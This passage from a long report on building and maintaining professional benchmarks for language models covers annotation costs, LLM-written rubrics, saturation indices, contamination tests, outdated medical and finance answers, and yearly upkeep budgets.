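Neither team reported how many hours its work took, but people still had to design the checks, review the goals and test the judges. For ComboShoppingBench, two annotators separately labelled 700 criteria in 30 answers, and an expert settled their disagreements. Most of this work is done once, so generating another hundred tasks for the same shop should take little human work. Another kind of shop would need more. Du and colleagues say a team would have to adapt and recheck how their program interprets product attributes.

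The method is harder to use in other sectors. A program can calculate growth rates from a table of company accounts, but it can't identify which adjustment an experienced analyst would question. No database lists the right treatment for every patient. Developers can still automate part of the work. In OfficeQA Pro V2, which Sugiura and colleagues mention, agents write, solve and check the questions, and people do only the final review.

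### LLMs in place of expert annotators

Developers could save much more if LLMs could also decide which answers are correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models written guidelines and asked them to label 200 texts from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. Experts had already agreed on the correct labels.

The four models that don't reason at length before answering matched the experts' labels in 64% to 69% of cases on average. Results ranged from 43% on one legal dataset to 86.5% on another. Telling these models to think step by step lowered each one's average, and in most comparisons the two reasoning models were not significantly better. Accuracy improved when three models discussed their answers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first answer, even when it was wrong and another model's was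 right.

These models are now far out of date, and the comparison was strict. In MedQADE, even a single physician matched the majority of nine others in only 88% of cases. Newer models do much better at applying criteria that people have written. The accounting judge, for example, agreed with 97% of experts' majority verdicts.

Writing the criteria is a different task, and two recent papers on it seem to disagree. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared LLM-written rubrics with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench and found little overlap in wording and only moderate similarity in content. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) found that LLM-written rubrics ranked AI-generated clinical notes much as clinicians' own rubrics did. The LLM-written rubrics agreed with individual clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, and each cost about a thousandth as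 much as a clinician's rubric.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a doctor's rubric checks the dose of a drug and a model's rubric checks whether the note mentions allergies. If careful notes usually get both right, the two rubrics will produce the same ranking. But only the doctor's rubric will catch a note that lists the allergies and gives ten times the right dose. *Case-Specific Rubrics* similarly warns that agreement on rankings does not make rubrics clinically equivalent. It suggests using LLM-written rubrics for most of the work and keeping enough clinician-written ones to check them against.

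Some developers try to improve LLM-written rubrics by testing them on real answers. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model and calculate for each criterion

$$e = \text{share of stronger answers that meet it} - \text{share of weaker answers that meet it}$$

If four of five stronger answers and one of three weaker answers meet a criterion, $e$ is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47, so the criterion helps tell the models apart. The program starts with the best of five draft rubrics, adds criteria for anything the draft missed, and removes criteria with $e$ below −0.10. Across professional, consumer and medical tasks, scores from the resulting rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's scores did.

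This filter is reliable only if the stronger model is better in every respect that matters. If it is more likely than the weaker one to state a doubtful diagnosis with confidence, a criterion against overconfidence would get a negative value, and the program might delete it even though an expert would want to keep it. *Xpertbench* describes the related risk that, when an LLM writes the criteria, the judge may reward answers that resemble its own style over good professional work.

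In finance, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) used LLMs to derive 14,450 possible criteria from reports on 104 questions, and other LLMs to select the useful ones. Experts took part only once, when three of them checked whether the automatic selection agreed with theirs on a sample. Because the criteria come from existing reports, they may miss a risk that all the reports overlooked. Experts have more control over IPO Finance Agent, a test on companies about to go public. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), models draft and revise its rubrics, but experts do the final review.

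For now, LLMs seem most useful for drafting criteria that experts then review, and for applying them on a large scale.

### Human hours per item

Checking 321 exam items took 12 hours, which is less time than writing two finance questions from scratch would take at the hypothetical budget's 7.6 hours per item. This comparison understates the work behind the exam items because it leaves out the time spent writing them. The hours for localisation also exclude the work of the physicians who wrote HealthBench, while the figures for new benchmarks include questions that the developers later dropped.

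| Route | Human hours per item | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Convert exams (JFinBench) | 0.04, for checking only | Difficulty, because leading models are near full marks on five of six exams; realism, because each question supplies the facts |
| Localise a benchmark (JHealthBench-L) | 1, as planned | Coverage, because the cases come from the original and may not include common local problems |
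| Generate tasks from a catalogue (EComAgentBench, ComboShoppingBench) | Not published | Realism, because a solution always exists and some requests repeat catalogue errors; coverage of anything the data doesn't contain |
| Write finance questions from scratch (hypothetical budget) | 7.6 | Coverage, because the cost limits the number of items |
| Write shopping questions from scratch (ShoppingComp) | 28, of which 7 by experts | Coverage, with only 145 items |

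## How benchmarks stop telling models apart

The work of building a benchmark is useful only while its scores separate the models people are choosing between. They stop doing so when the best models' scores cluster near the maximum, which is called *saturation*, or well below it, which is called *stagnation*.

### Three causes of rising scores

Scores can rise because models got better at the work, because test items leaked into their training data (*contamination*), or because developers tuned their models to the test's format. The score is the same in each case, but the causes predict different results when researchers change the questions or the format:

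| Cause of a high score | New questions, same format | Same questions, new format |
|---|---|---|
| Better at the work | Stays high | Stays high |
| Leaked items | Falls | Falls less on leaked items than on others |
| Tuned to the format | Stays high | Falls |

A benchmark can stop telling models apart for several reasons at once. One is tuning models on its tasks, which isn't necessarily cheating. Qwen3-4B improved after training on ShoppingBench tasks, and a shop would welcome a similar gain, though it might not carry over to a different shop.

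### Tests with new questions

Sugiura and colleagues chose Japanese finance exams from 2026 to limit contamination. The best models still scored close to full marks on most of them, so leaked questions are probably not the main reason models pass such exams. But new exams resemble old ones, so the models may have been tuned to the format.

Results from other exams are similar but less conclusive. *PersianMedQA* (2025) compared models' accuracy on Iranian medical exams from 2011 to 2024 and found no drop in the last two years, which were too recent for most of the models' training data. Accuracy dipped on the 2020 and 2021 exams, probably because they were harder, and such swings could hide a small effect of leaked questions. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested models on paywalled mock exams for investment analysts, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% at the first level. Despite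 the paywall, paraphrased questions may have reached the training data.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) tested its medical model on 100 new questions written by physicians. The model scored 73.0%, compared with an average of 75.1% on public benchmarks. The paper concludes that memorisation did not inflate the benchmark scores, but the margin of error with 100 questions is about 9 points, so the result rules out only a large effect. The paper also found that the model's fine-tuning data shared very few eight-word sequences with the test questions, but this check doesn't cover what the underlying model was trained on before fine-tuning.

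### The same questions without answer options

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical exam questions, with and without the answer options. An LLM judge compared the free-text answers with the reference answers. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 points. The two models with special medical training, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

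Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the answer options. But some of the drop in scores when the options are removed occurs because certain questions make no sense without them. For example, one item in MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, requires test-takers to identify "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth. Many statements about the tooth are true, so even a dentist couldn't identify the intended one without the options.

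Awkward questions can't explain the whole drop, though. MedBullets consists of patient cases, most of which should make sense without options, and Qwen 3.5 9B still lost 35.3 points there. Doctors would also do worse without the options, but there is no human comparison to show how much worse. If they lost 20 points, the models' 31-point drop would look much less alarming.

The question format also affects comparisons between models. Developers' larger models outscored their smaller ones by 10.1 points when questions included answer options and by 13.4 points when they didn't. A hospital that needs a small model to run on its own computers could therefore underestimate how much quality it gives up if it relies on multiple-choice scores.

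### Signs that a model has seen a question

Nananukul and Kejriwal also reversed the task by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%.

A successful reconstruction suggests that the model has seen the question, but doesn't prove it. Given the options migraine, tension headache, sinus infection and bleeding around the brain, a model could guess that the question describes a sudden, severe headache.

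To see how much familiarity could matter, let $r$ be the share of questions a model can reconstruct, $A_r$ its accuracy on those questions and $A_u$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy $A$ then exceeds $A_u$ by

$$A - A_u = r\,(A_r - A_u)$$

On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. For a model that can reconstruct 26.8% of the questions, this adds about 2 points to the overall score. The true effect of memory may be smaller, because simple questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, or larger, because a model could remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question.

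Removing the answer options widened the gap between the two groups of questions from 7.4 to 14.5 points. One would expect this from leaked items, since a remembered answer helps more when the model can't pick it from a list.

For finance, *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar test. Researchers hid one of the wrong options and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess it. All three succeeded much more often on two older finance benchmarks, xFinBench and BizBench, than on newly generated finance questions. Memorization is a likely reason, but a model could also guess the hidden option from a pattern in the others, such as 20% after 5%, 10% and 15%.

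Some tests find no signs of memorization. *MedFact* (2025) gave nine models the first half of Chinese medical texts, and their continuations shared little wording with the real second halves. This makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, though a model could still remember the content.

### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can find a leaked answer even if it never saw the question in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the searches that Tongyi Deep Research ran on six medical benchmarks. The agent found a page with both the question and its answer for about 24% of 2,089 MedMCQA questions, but for less than 3% of MedQA questions.

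On the MedMCQA questions with leaked answers, the agent was right about 95% of the time. Leaving those questions out would lower its overall score from 87% to about 85%. Web access raised the score by 15 points, so leaked answers seem to explain only a small part of the gain, if the questions with leaks were about as hard as the others. The automatic detector also misses some leaks; in a check on MedBullets, it found 83% of the leaks that people had identified.

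A high leak rate doesn't always raise the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

In finance, a model may also have memorized the outcome it is supposed to predict. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), models answered questions about past market trends from memory with 90% accuracy. According to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), *Profit Mirage* also found that most published trading agents failed to beat simple baselines when tested on periods after their training data ended. The simulation of fund investors described earlier covers 2021 to 2026, so an adviser model that has memorized events from those years could have an unfair advantage.

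### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index of how closely the best models are bunched together. It compares the gap between the best model and the $k$-th best, usually the fifth, with the error expected from a limited number of questions:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_k(1-s_k)}{n^{\alpha}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_k}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

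Here $s_1$ and $s_k$ are the two scores as fractions, $n$ is the number of questions, and $SE$ is the standard error of the gap between the scores. If the gap is tiny compared with $SE$, $R$ is near 0 and the index $S$ is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when $S$ is at least 0.7 and "very high" when it is at least 0.9.

Akhtar and colleagues set the exponent $\alpha$ to 0.5, so 450 questions count as only 21. Ordinary statistics would use $\alpha = 1$, but the benchmarks in the study have anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and the largest would then almost always look unsaturated.

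Finance Agent v2 shows how much this choice matters. In June 2026, Vals AI listed the top three models at 57.86%, 56.31% and 53.92%, based on 450 private questions. The following is a rough calculation with $k = 3$, not a published result:

| Step | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between first and third | 3.94 points | 3.94 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 15.2 points | 3.3 points |
| R | 0.26 | 1.19 |
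| Index | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The same scores count as very high saturation in one column and low saturation in the other. Even the low value doesn't mean the test reliably separates the three models. By the usual 95% standard, the gap would have to be at least 6.5 points, which would put the index at about 0.02.

The formula probably overstates the error. It treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. It also treats each score as an average of right-or-wrong answers, although Vals AI gives partial credit and averages three runs. A question-by-question comparison might still show a difference between the models.

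### Saturation or stagnation

The same rough calculation for two other sets of results shows a second problem. Freyer and colleagues measured the MedQA scores, and the November calculation assumes that Finance Agent v2.1 still has 450 private test questions.

| Benchmark | First | Third | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2, June 2026 | 57.86% | 53.92% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
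| Finance Agent v2.1, November 2026 | 69.47% | 67.85% | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| MedQA, October 2026 | 96.86% | 95.52% | 0.92 | 0.04 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, Finance Agent looks slightly more saturated than MedQA, although its best models still lose 30 to 40 points. The index uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so it measures only how close together the leaders are. Finance Agent's June result is better described as stagnation, but by November the leaders' scores were much higher and even closer together.

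Some scores stagnate because questions lack necessary information that better reasoning can't recover. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorted 10,198 practice questions for finance exams by how well 17 models answered them. The best score on the 1,437 hardest questions was 34.7%, but 1,065 of them were missing information needed for the answer, such as a table or case description. On the 372 complete questions, the best score was 54.6%.

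Scores on PubMedQA, which tests whether models can judge if a study's abstract supports a conclusion, have been stalled for longer. GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023, and the best of the models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in September 2026 scored 81.6%. All 12 models in their main comparison missed the same 42 of the 500 questions. Several of these depend on whether a cautious finding counts as "yes" or "maybe", so the models may already score as high as the reference answers allow.

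### Findings from 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated their index for 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts depend heavily on $\alpha$. Changing it from 0.5 to 1 left the order of the benchmarks similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category, out of five.

Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the index is 0.98 for a test with 100 questions and 0.82 for one with 10,000. The correlation therefore isn't independent evidence for building larger tests, though the advice is sound because more questions make small differences easier to detect.

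Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were also less saturated than others of a similar age. This is encouraging for sector benchmarks, which depend on expensive professional labour. But only two of the 60 benchmarks, MedQA and HEAD-QA, are specifically medical, and none is about finance.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is mixed. Of benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. They suspect that developers gradually optimise for a fixed test, but models have also had more time to make real progress on older tests, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

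Private test sets showed no detectable benefit, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one. If privacy cut the saturation rate from a half to a quarter, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall from two to one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The sample is therefore too small to show that privacy has no effect.

Even a private test will saturate once models can do the work. Keeping a test private mainly makes it less likely that a high score comes from leaked answers. A benchmark with public and private halves can also help detect leaks, since a model that has seen the public questions should do better on that half.

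Comparing scores on the public and private halves works only if the halves are equally hard. Lin and colleagues published 5,110 questions and kept 5,088 private, but they put the mock and practice exams in the public half. That half has almost twice as many questions from the first level of the investment analyst exam as the private half, so a difference in scores could come from the mix of questions. A random split would avoid this. Vals AI comes closer to a fair comparison because it gave its public, licensed and private sets a similar mix of categories and difficulty.

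### MedQA from 2022 to 2026

MedQA went from too hard to too easy for the best models in about four years. The scores below come from different test setups, so small differences between them mean little.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Best model trained for the task | 50.3% |
| 2022 | Codex, with examples and step-by-step reasoning | 60.2% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% |
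| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% |

Codex barely reached 60%, the pass mark for humans. A year later, Med-PaLM 2 scored within a point of the 87% that Nananukul and Kejriwal give for human experts. Scores then took three years to rise another 10 points.

About half of the test no longer contributes to the ranking. All 12 of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models answered 668 of the 1,273 questions correctly, and all of them missed another 12. Only the remaining 593 questions affect the ranking, and the top two models got the same score on those.

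The highest achievable score is probably a little below 100%. All 12 models missed the same 107 questions across the study's four benchmarks, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 107 reference answers and judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No doctor has confirmed these verdicts, and models can share a mistake. But GPT-6.1 Sol missed only 40 MedQA questions in October, so even a few faulty reference answers would account for a noticeable share of its errors.

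Memorization, the multiple-choice format and real improvement may all have contributed to the rise in MedQA scores. Memorization seems to explain only a few points. The format seems to matter more, since scores drop sharply when the answer options are removed. Real improvement probably explains much of the rest, since models also do well on recent exams.

### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can mean models have mastered a task. That conclusion holds only if the test covers the work well and its ceiling reflects correct answers. A shop should be pleased if every agent it considers can complete a checkout, as GPT-5.4 did in all of WebMall's checkout tasks. It can then choose among them by price or by how well they find products.

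A saturated test can still be useful for weaker models. In September 2026, the six smaller models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison scored between 67.5% and 94.0% on MedQA. A hospital could use MedQA to reject the worst of them, or to check that an update hasn't made a model it already uses worse.

Small differences between high scores can still matter. An agent that completes 97% of orders fails three times as often as one that completes 99%, and a large shop would notice the difference within a day. Detecting this gap with 95% confidence would require at least 375 checkout tasks, about four times the total number of tasks in WebMall.

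## How correct answers go out of date, and the cost of upkeep

A benchmark can separate models clearly but rank them in the wrong order if it contains *outdated answers*. These are reference answers that were right when written but are wrong now because the facts or rules have changed. On those questions, a model with current knowledge scores lower than one with old knowledge.

In finance, companies publish new accounts every quarter, and governments revise tax and accounting rules. Companies may also restate their accounts, publishing corrected figures for an earlier period. In medicine, authorities revise guidelines, drug approvals and vaccination schedules. Online shops change fastest, since prices and stock can change within a day. Manufacturers also discontinue products.

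### How a current model loses points

The Dayforce question in BigFinanceBench asks about "last year", and its rubric gives two points for identifying 2024 as the latest year. An agent that answers in 2026 using the 2025 figures would fail eight of the first ten criteria and lose 14 of their 17 points, even if its method were perfect.

Cancer treatment is a larger example. *MedGUIDE* (2025) consists of multiple-choice questions based on decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US alliance of cancer centres, and cites the NCCN's 2023 guidelines. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) had experts compare MedGUIDE's questions on two cancers with the latest guidelines. The researchers also tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after training it on current NCCN recommendations.

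| | Lung cancer (non-small-cell) | Liver cancer |
|---|---|---|
| New guideline versions per year | 4–6 | 1–3 |
| MedGUIDE questions that match the latest guideline | 43.8% | 92.2% |
| MedGUIDE score before and after training | 32.7% → 23.2% | 63.1% → 82.1% |
| Score on a test with current answers, before and after | 44.8% → 58.4% | 63.9% → 80.8% |

After training, the model scored higher on the current test for both lung and liver cancer, but lower on MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions. Its score on MedGUIDE's liver cancer questions rose, so the training probably didn't just make it worse at MedGUIDE's format. The two tests' scores aren't directly comparable, because the current test covers staging (how far a cancer has spread) instead of treatment decisions.

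Large models did much better on the same lung cancer questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%. If the experts' review is right, a model that always gave the current recommendation could score at most 43.8%, so Gemini must have chosen outdated answers to at least 41% of the questions. Its knowledge may be out of date, or the current recommendation may be missing from the answer options, which would make the outdated one the closest choice. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, from October 2026, still tests models on all 7,747 MedGUIDE questions.

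Other research suggests that models often remember the older medical answer. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed over the years and found that they did better on the older knowledge. An outdated medical benchmark may therefore hide this weakness. On general knowledge, however, *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that models mostly agreed more with current facts than with old benchmarks' reference answers, so an outdated general benchmark may penalise models for correct answers.

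In shopping, the gaming mouse request in ShoppingComp shows how an answer could go out of date. Tou and colleagues found three mice that met every requirement. Suppose one is discontinued and another manufacturer releases a mouse that also fits. An agent that recommends the two remaining mice and the new one would be correct but would get a product-match score of only 67%, while an agent that recommends the original three would score 100% even though customers can no longer buy one of them.

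ShoppingComp's second score would stay accurate better because it checks each recommended product against the customer's requirements instead of against a fixed list. The new mouse would get full credit, although the score might still not reflect that the old one is unavailable.

### Fixing the date or the rules

The cheapest way to keep answers from going out of date is to put a date in the question. BigFinanceBench's rules ban phrases such as "the latest quarter" and "the last three fiscal years", though the Dayforce question breaks this rule. In JFinBench, the Japanese exam benchmark, Sugiura and colleagues state the exam date in every prompt and tell the model which day's laws apply, for example those in force on April 1, 2026. In one run with web access, an agent looked up the laws for the specified date in the government's database and correctly answered a question it had got wrong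 without tools.

Adding a date to a question takes little work, but the question gradually becomes a test of outdated knowledge. In 2029, a high score on the 2026 tax exam would show that a model can apply the 2026 rules, but its users would mostly need the 2029 ones.

Even a question that gives a date can have two defensible answers if the company later restates its results. For example, a company might report revenue of $500 million for 2024 and correct it to $480 million a year later. BigFinanceBench's criteria specify the value and the period but usually not the document, so an agent that finds the corrected figure could lose points. The question should therefore ask for revenue "as first reported" or name the filing.

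In medicine, developers can include the guideline in the question. MEGA-CDP, another benchmark that *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* uses, gives the model a patient record and the relevant guideline, and grades both the path through the guideline and the conclusion. The answer stays correct for that version of the guideline even if the guideline is later revised. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a model knows the current guideline without being shown it.

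*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) instead tests models on the changes themselves. Each item pairs an earlier recommendation with a newer one, which is the reference answer. The model answers once from memory, once after seeing the earlier recommendation, and once after also seeing the evidence for the revision. If it succeeds only with the evidence, it probably didn't know about the change but can apply it. Developers could reuse expired items this way, although the newer answers will eventually expire too.

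A sandbox freezes a whole shop at one date. WebMall's offers come from October 2024, so the cheapest offer for a given product never changes. The software still needs maintenance, and the shop will never stock a product released after that month. An agent might therefore do well in the sandbox but recommend obsolete electronics to real customers.

### New cases every week or every six months

Developers can also keep adding new questions. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects cases every week from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese. It uses only discussions from 2023 or later in which at least one verified physician replied.

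One LLM extracts the patient's details, the question and the physician's advice. A second checks whether the question makes sense, whether there is enough information to answer it, and whether medical sources support the advice. A third confirms that every detail appears in the original discussion. Another LLM then turns the advice into a rubric. By February 2026, this process had produced 2,756 cases with 16,702 criteria. Two physicians reviewed 292 of the criteria; one approved 96% and the other 91%.

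The second check discards a case if medical sources contradict any part of the advice, so it could remove some of the newest medical knowledge. If a physician follows a guideline published last week and the sources still describe the old treatment, the check may discard good advice.

The best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. Yan and colleagues also scored each model on cases from after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data ends, or after its release if the cutoff was unknown. On these cases, 32 of the 38 models scored lower than on the full set, by at most 3.99 points. Six models also answered cases from January 2026 with and without a search of medical sources. Four of them show the range:

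| Model | All cases, no search | January 2026, no search | January 2026, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.23% | 36.84% | 37.17% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.28% | 24.21% | 27.39% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.46% | 16.19% | 20.45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.45% | 8.68% | 15.47% |

Yan and colleagues attribute the lower scores on new cases to leaked test cases and outdated knowledge, but their comparison can't separate the two. The January cases may also have been harder. Search helped every model, which is consistent with outdated knowledge, but without a similar test on older cases, it is unclear whether search helps more with new ones. Their error analysis is also evidence against missing knowledge as the main explanation. Among the lowest-scoring answers from leading models, gaps in knowledge were the main cause in at most about 8% of cases, and failure to adapt advice to the patient in 35% to 48%.

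Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) renew their benchmark, *LiveClin*, twice a year using newly published case reports. LLMs write and revise the questions, and physicians check them. GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from before its knowledge cutoff and almost 10 percentage points lower on later ones. As with LiveMedBench, some of this drop could be because the later cases are harder.

Checking one edition took physicians 1,772 hours and cost about $42,300. They approved 1,822 sets of questions, each based on one patient, so a set took just under an hour and cost $23 on average. Two editions a year would cost about $85,000, excluding model fees.

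Developers have to recheck or remove old cases as well as add new ones. A LiveMedBench case from 2023, for example, can contain advice that has since changed.

### Correcting answers and linking versions

Records make these checks easier. For their Japanese version of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues published the origin of every criterion, its intermediate versions and the physicians' reasons for changes, partly to simplify future updates. If the emergency advice for a disease changes, a developer can look up the affected criteria instead of rereading all 1,022. Developers can keep such records with little extra work while building the benchmark, but someone still has to notice that the advice has changed.

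Developers can also generate questions from a structured version of the guideline and regenerate them after each revision. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025) proposes this because developers can't regenerate existing patient scenarios and conversations whenever a guideline changes. The generated questions are easier to update but resemble real consultations less closely.

If only a reference answer changes, the benchmark's developer can regrade models' saved answers. If the question changes too, the models have to answer again, which may be impossible if a model's developer has withdrawn it. Scores from the old and new versions then can't be compared directly.

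To link two versions, a developer can test some models on both. In this hypothetical example, three models took both tests and a new model, D, took only the second:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 38% |
| B | 60% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 62% |
| D | – | 68% |

D's 68% looks worse than C's 70% on version 1, but version 2 is harder. A simple formula converts a version 2 score $y$ into an estimated version 1 score $x$:

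$$x = m_1 + \frac{s_1}{s_2}\,(y - m_2)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average scores of the three shared models on versions 1 and 2, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of those scores. The averages are 60 and 50, and the standard deviations are 10 and 12. D's estimated score on version 1 is therefore 60 + (10/12) × 18, or 75%.

Adding the average difference of 10 points would give 78% instead. The estimate depends on the method partly because D scored higher than any of the shared models. A developer should therefore include strong and weak models among the shared models, and add new ones before the old ones become unavailable.

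Linking also requires both versions to rank the models in roughly the same order, and outdated answers can change that order. On lung cancer, Huang and colleagues' original model was 9.5 points ahead of the retrained one on MedGUIDE but 13.6 points behind on the current test, so no formula that preserves the order of the scores can convert one result into the other.

Developers can also keep some questions in both versions of a benchmark and compare models on those alone. This works even for withdrawn models if their scores on individual questions are available. But the questions that stay valid long enough to reuse are usually about stable facts, so they are a poor test of whether models keep up with changes.

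### The weighting of 452 benchmarks

A bank that can't maintain its own benchmark can combine public ones and give less weight to those that have lost their value. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, which Blair Hudson of Commonwealth Bank of Australia published in July 2026, does this for 452 benchmarks. Hudson notes that internal tests need regular revision as products and regulations change, and that organisations often underestimate the cost. Each public benchmark $b$ receives the weight

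$$w_b = \text{discrimination}_b \times \text{coverage}_b \times \text{recency}_b$$

Discrimination measures how far apart the scores of the top ten models from the past 12 months are. Coverage is the share of recent models that have a score on the benchmark, and recency measures how new those models are. Each factor ranges from 0 to 1, and the benchmark's weight is the product of the three. A benchmark with a discrimination of 0.9 separates models well, but its weight is only 0.054 if its coverage is 0.2 and its recency is 0.3.

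The weights then determine how much each benchmark affects a model's rating under Elo, a system best known from chess. Whenever two models have scores on the same benchmark, the higher-scoring model gains rating points. A win over an equally rated model adds 16 points if the benchmark's weight is 1, but only 0.9 if it is 0.054.

This method automatically reduces the influence of saturated tests and allows comparisons between models that took different tests. It can't detect outdated answers, because recency refers to the age of the models, not the facts. Outdated answers may even raise a benchmark's weight. Huang and colleagues tested nine models without extra training, which scored between 23.6% and 85.1% on MedGUIDE's mostly outdated lung cancer questions and between 56.3% and 90.5% on its liver cancer questions. The wider spread would give the lung cancer questions more weight if the other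 two factors were equal.

The weighting also affects the rankings only slightly, since equal weights gave a similar order, with an average rank correlation of about 0.91. The rankings therefore depend less on Hudson's choice of formula, but the formula also can't correct much.

Specialised finance tests are at a disadvantage because few developers report scores on them. Hudson acknowledges this, and also that public benchmarks have limited coverage of finance and compliance and don't test whether a model follows a particular country's rules. The ratings are also hard to compare over time, because an average model always has a rating of 50. If its model's rating falls, a bank can't tell from the rating alone whether the model has become worse or competing models have improved.

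### Yearly upkeep of a 500-item test

The cost of upkeep depends mainly on how quickly answers expire. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites research in which about 20% of guideline recommendations were out of date within three years. In *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, 25 of 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines potentially needed an update after roughly four to five years. If a share $v$ is still valid after $t$ years, the average yearly expiry rate is

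$$e = 1 - v^{1/t}$$

| Source of the answers | Outdated | Time | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE, liver cancer | 7.8% | about 3 years | 3% |
| Spanish guidelines | up to 22% | 4–5 years | 5% |
| Guidelines in earlier research | 20% | 3 years | 7% |
| MedGUIDE, lung cancer | 56.2% | about 3 years | 24% |

The following estimate assumes that 7% or 24% of the items in a hypothetical 500-item test expire each year, which is 35 or 120 items. It uses the earlier budget's figures of $90 an hour and about $501 to write, filter and review each new item.

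| Task | Assumption | 7% expire | 24% expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every item | 15 minutes each | $11,250 | $11,250 |
| Replace outdated items | $501 each | $17,535 | $60,120 |
| Recheck the judge | 500 verdicts, 2 minutes each | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Maintain the harness | 80 hours | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Link the versions | 5 models, 3 runs, $1 per question | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Total | | $44,985 | $87,570 |

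Upkeep would therefore cost about 13% or 26% of the original $343,200 every year. The 15-minute check is realistic only if the developer has kept good records of its sources. If experts needed an hour per item because they had to find the sources again, the cost would rise by $33,750 a year. Correcting an item can be much cheaper than replacing it. If experts could correct half of the 120 expired items in two hours each, the developer would save about $19,000.

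Without upkeep, about 80% of the answers would still be right after three years at the lower rate and 44% at the higher one. A model with perfectly current knowledge could score no higher than those percentages.

LiveClin's method could make it affordable to replace the whole test. Checking 500 new question sets would cost about $44,000 if physicians earned $90 an hour instead of the $24 that LiveClin's physicians received. That is almost the same as the cost of maintaining the hypothetical test at the lower expiry rate. But that estimate excludes model fees, and LiveClin uses multiple-choice questions, which are easier to check than rubrics for open-ended answers.

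An open-web shopping test could cost far more to maintain. A ShoppingComp item took about 6.9 expert hours and 20.7 annotator hours, which would cost $1,242 at $90 an hour for experts and $30 for annotators. If half of 500 items expired each year and each replacement took as much work, the developer would spend about $310,000 a year on replacements. Most expired items would probably need only a new product list, since the customer's requirements would stay the same. Annotators would still have to search for suitable products and check each one against the requirements.
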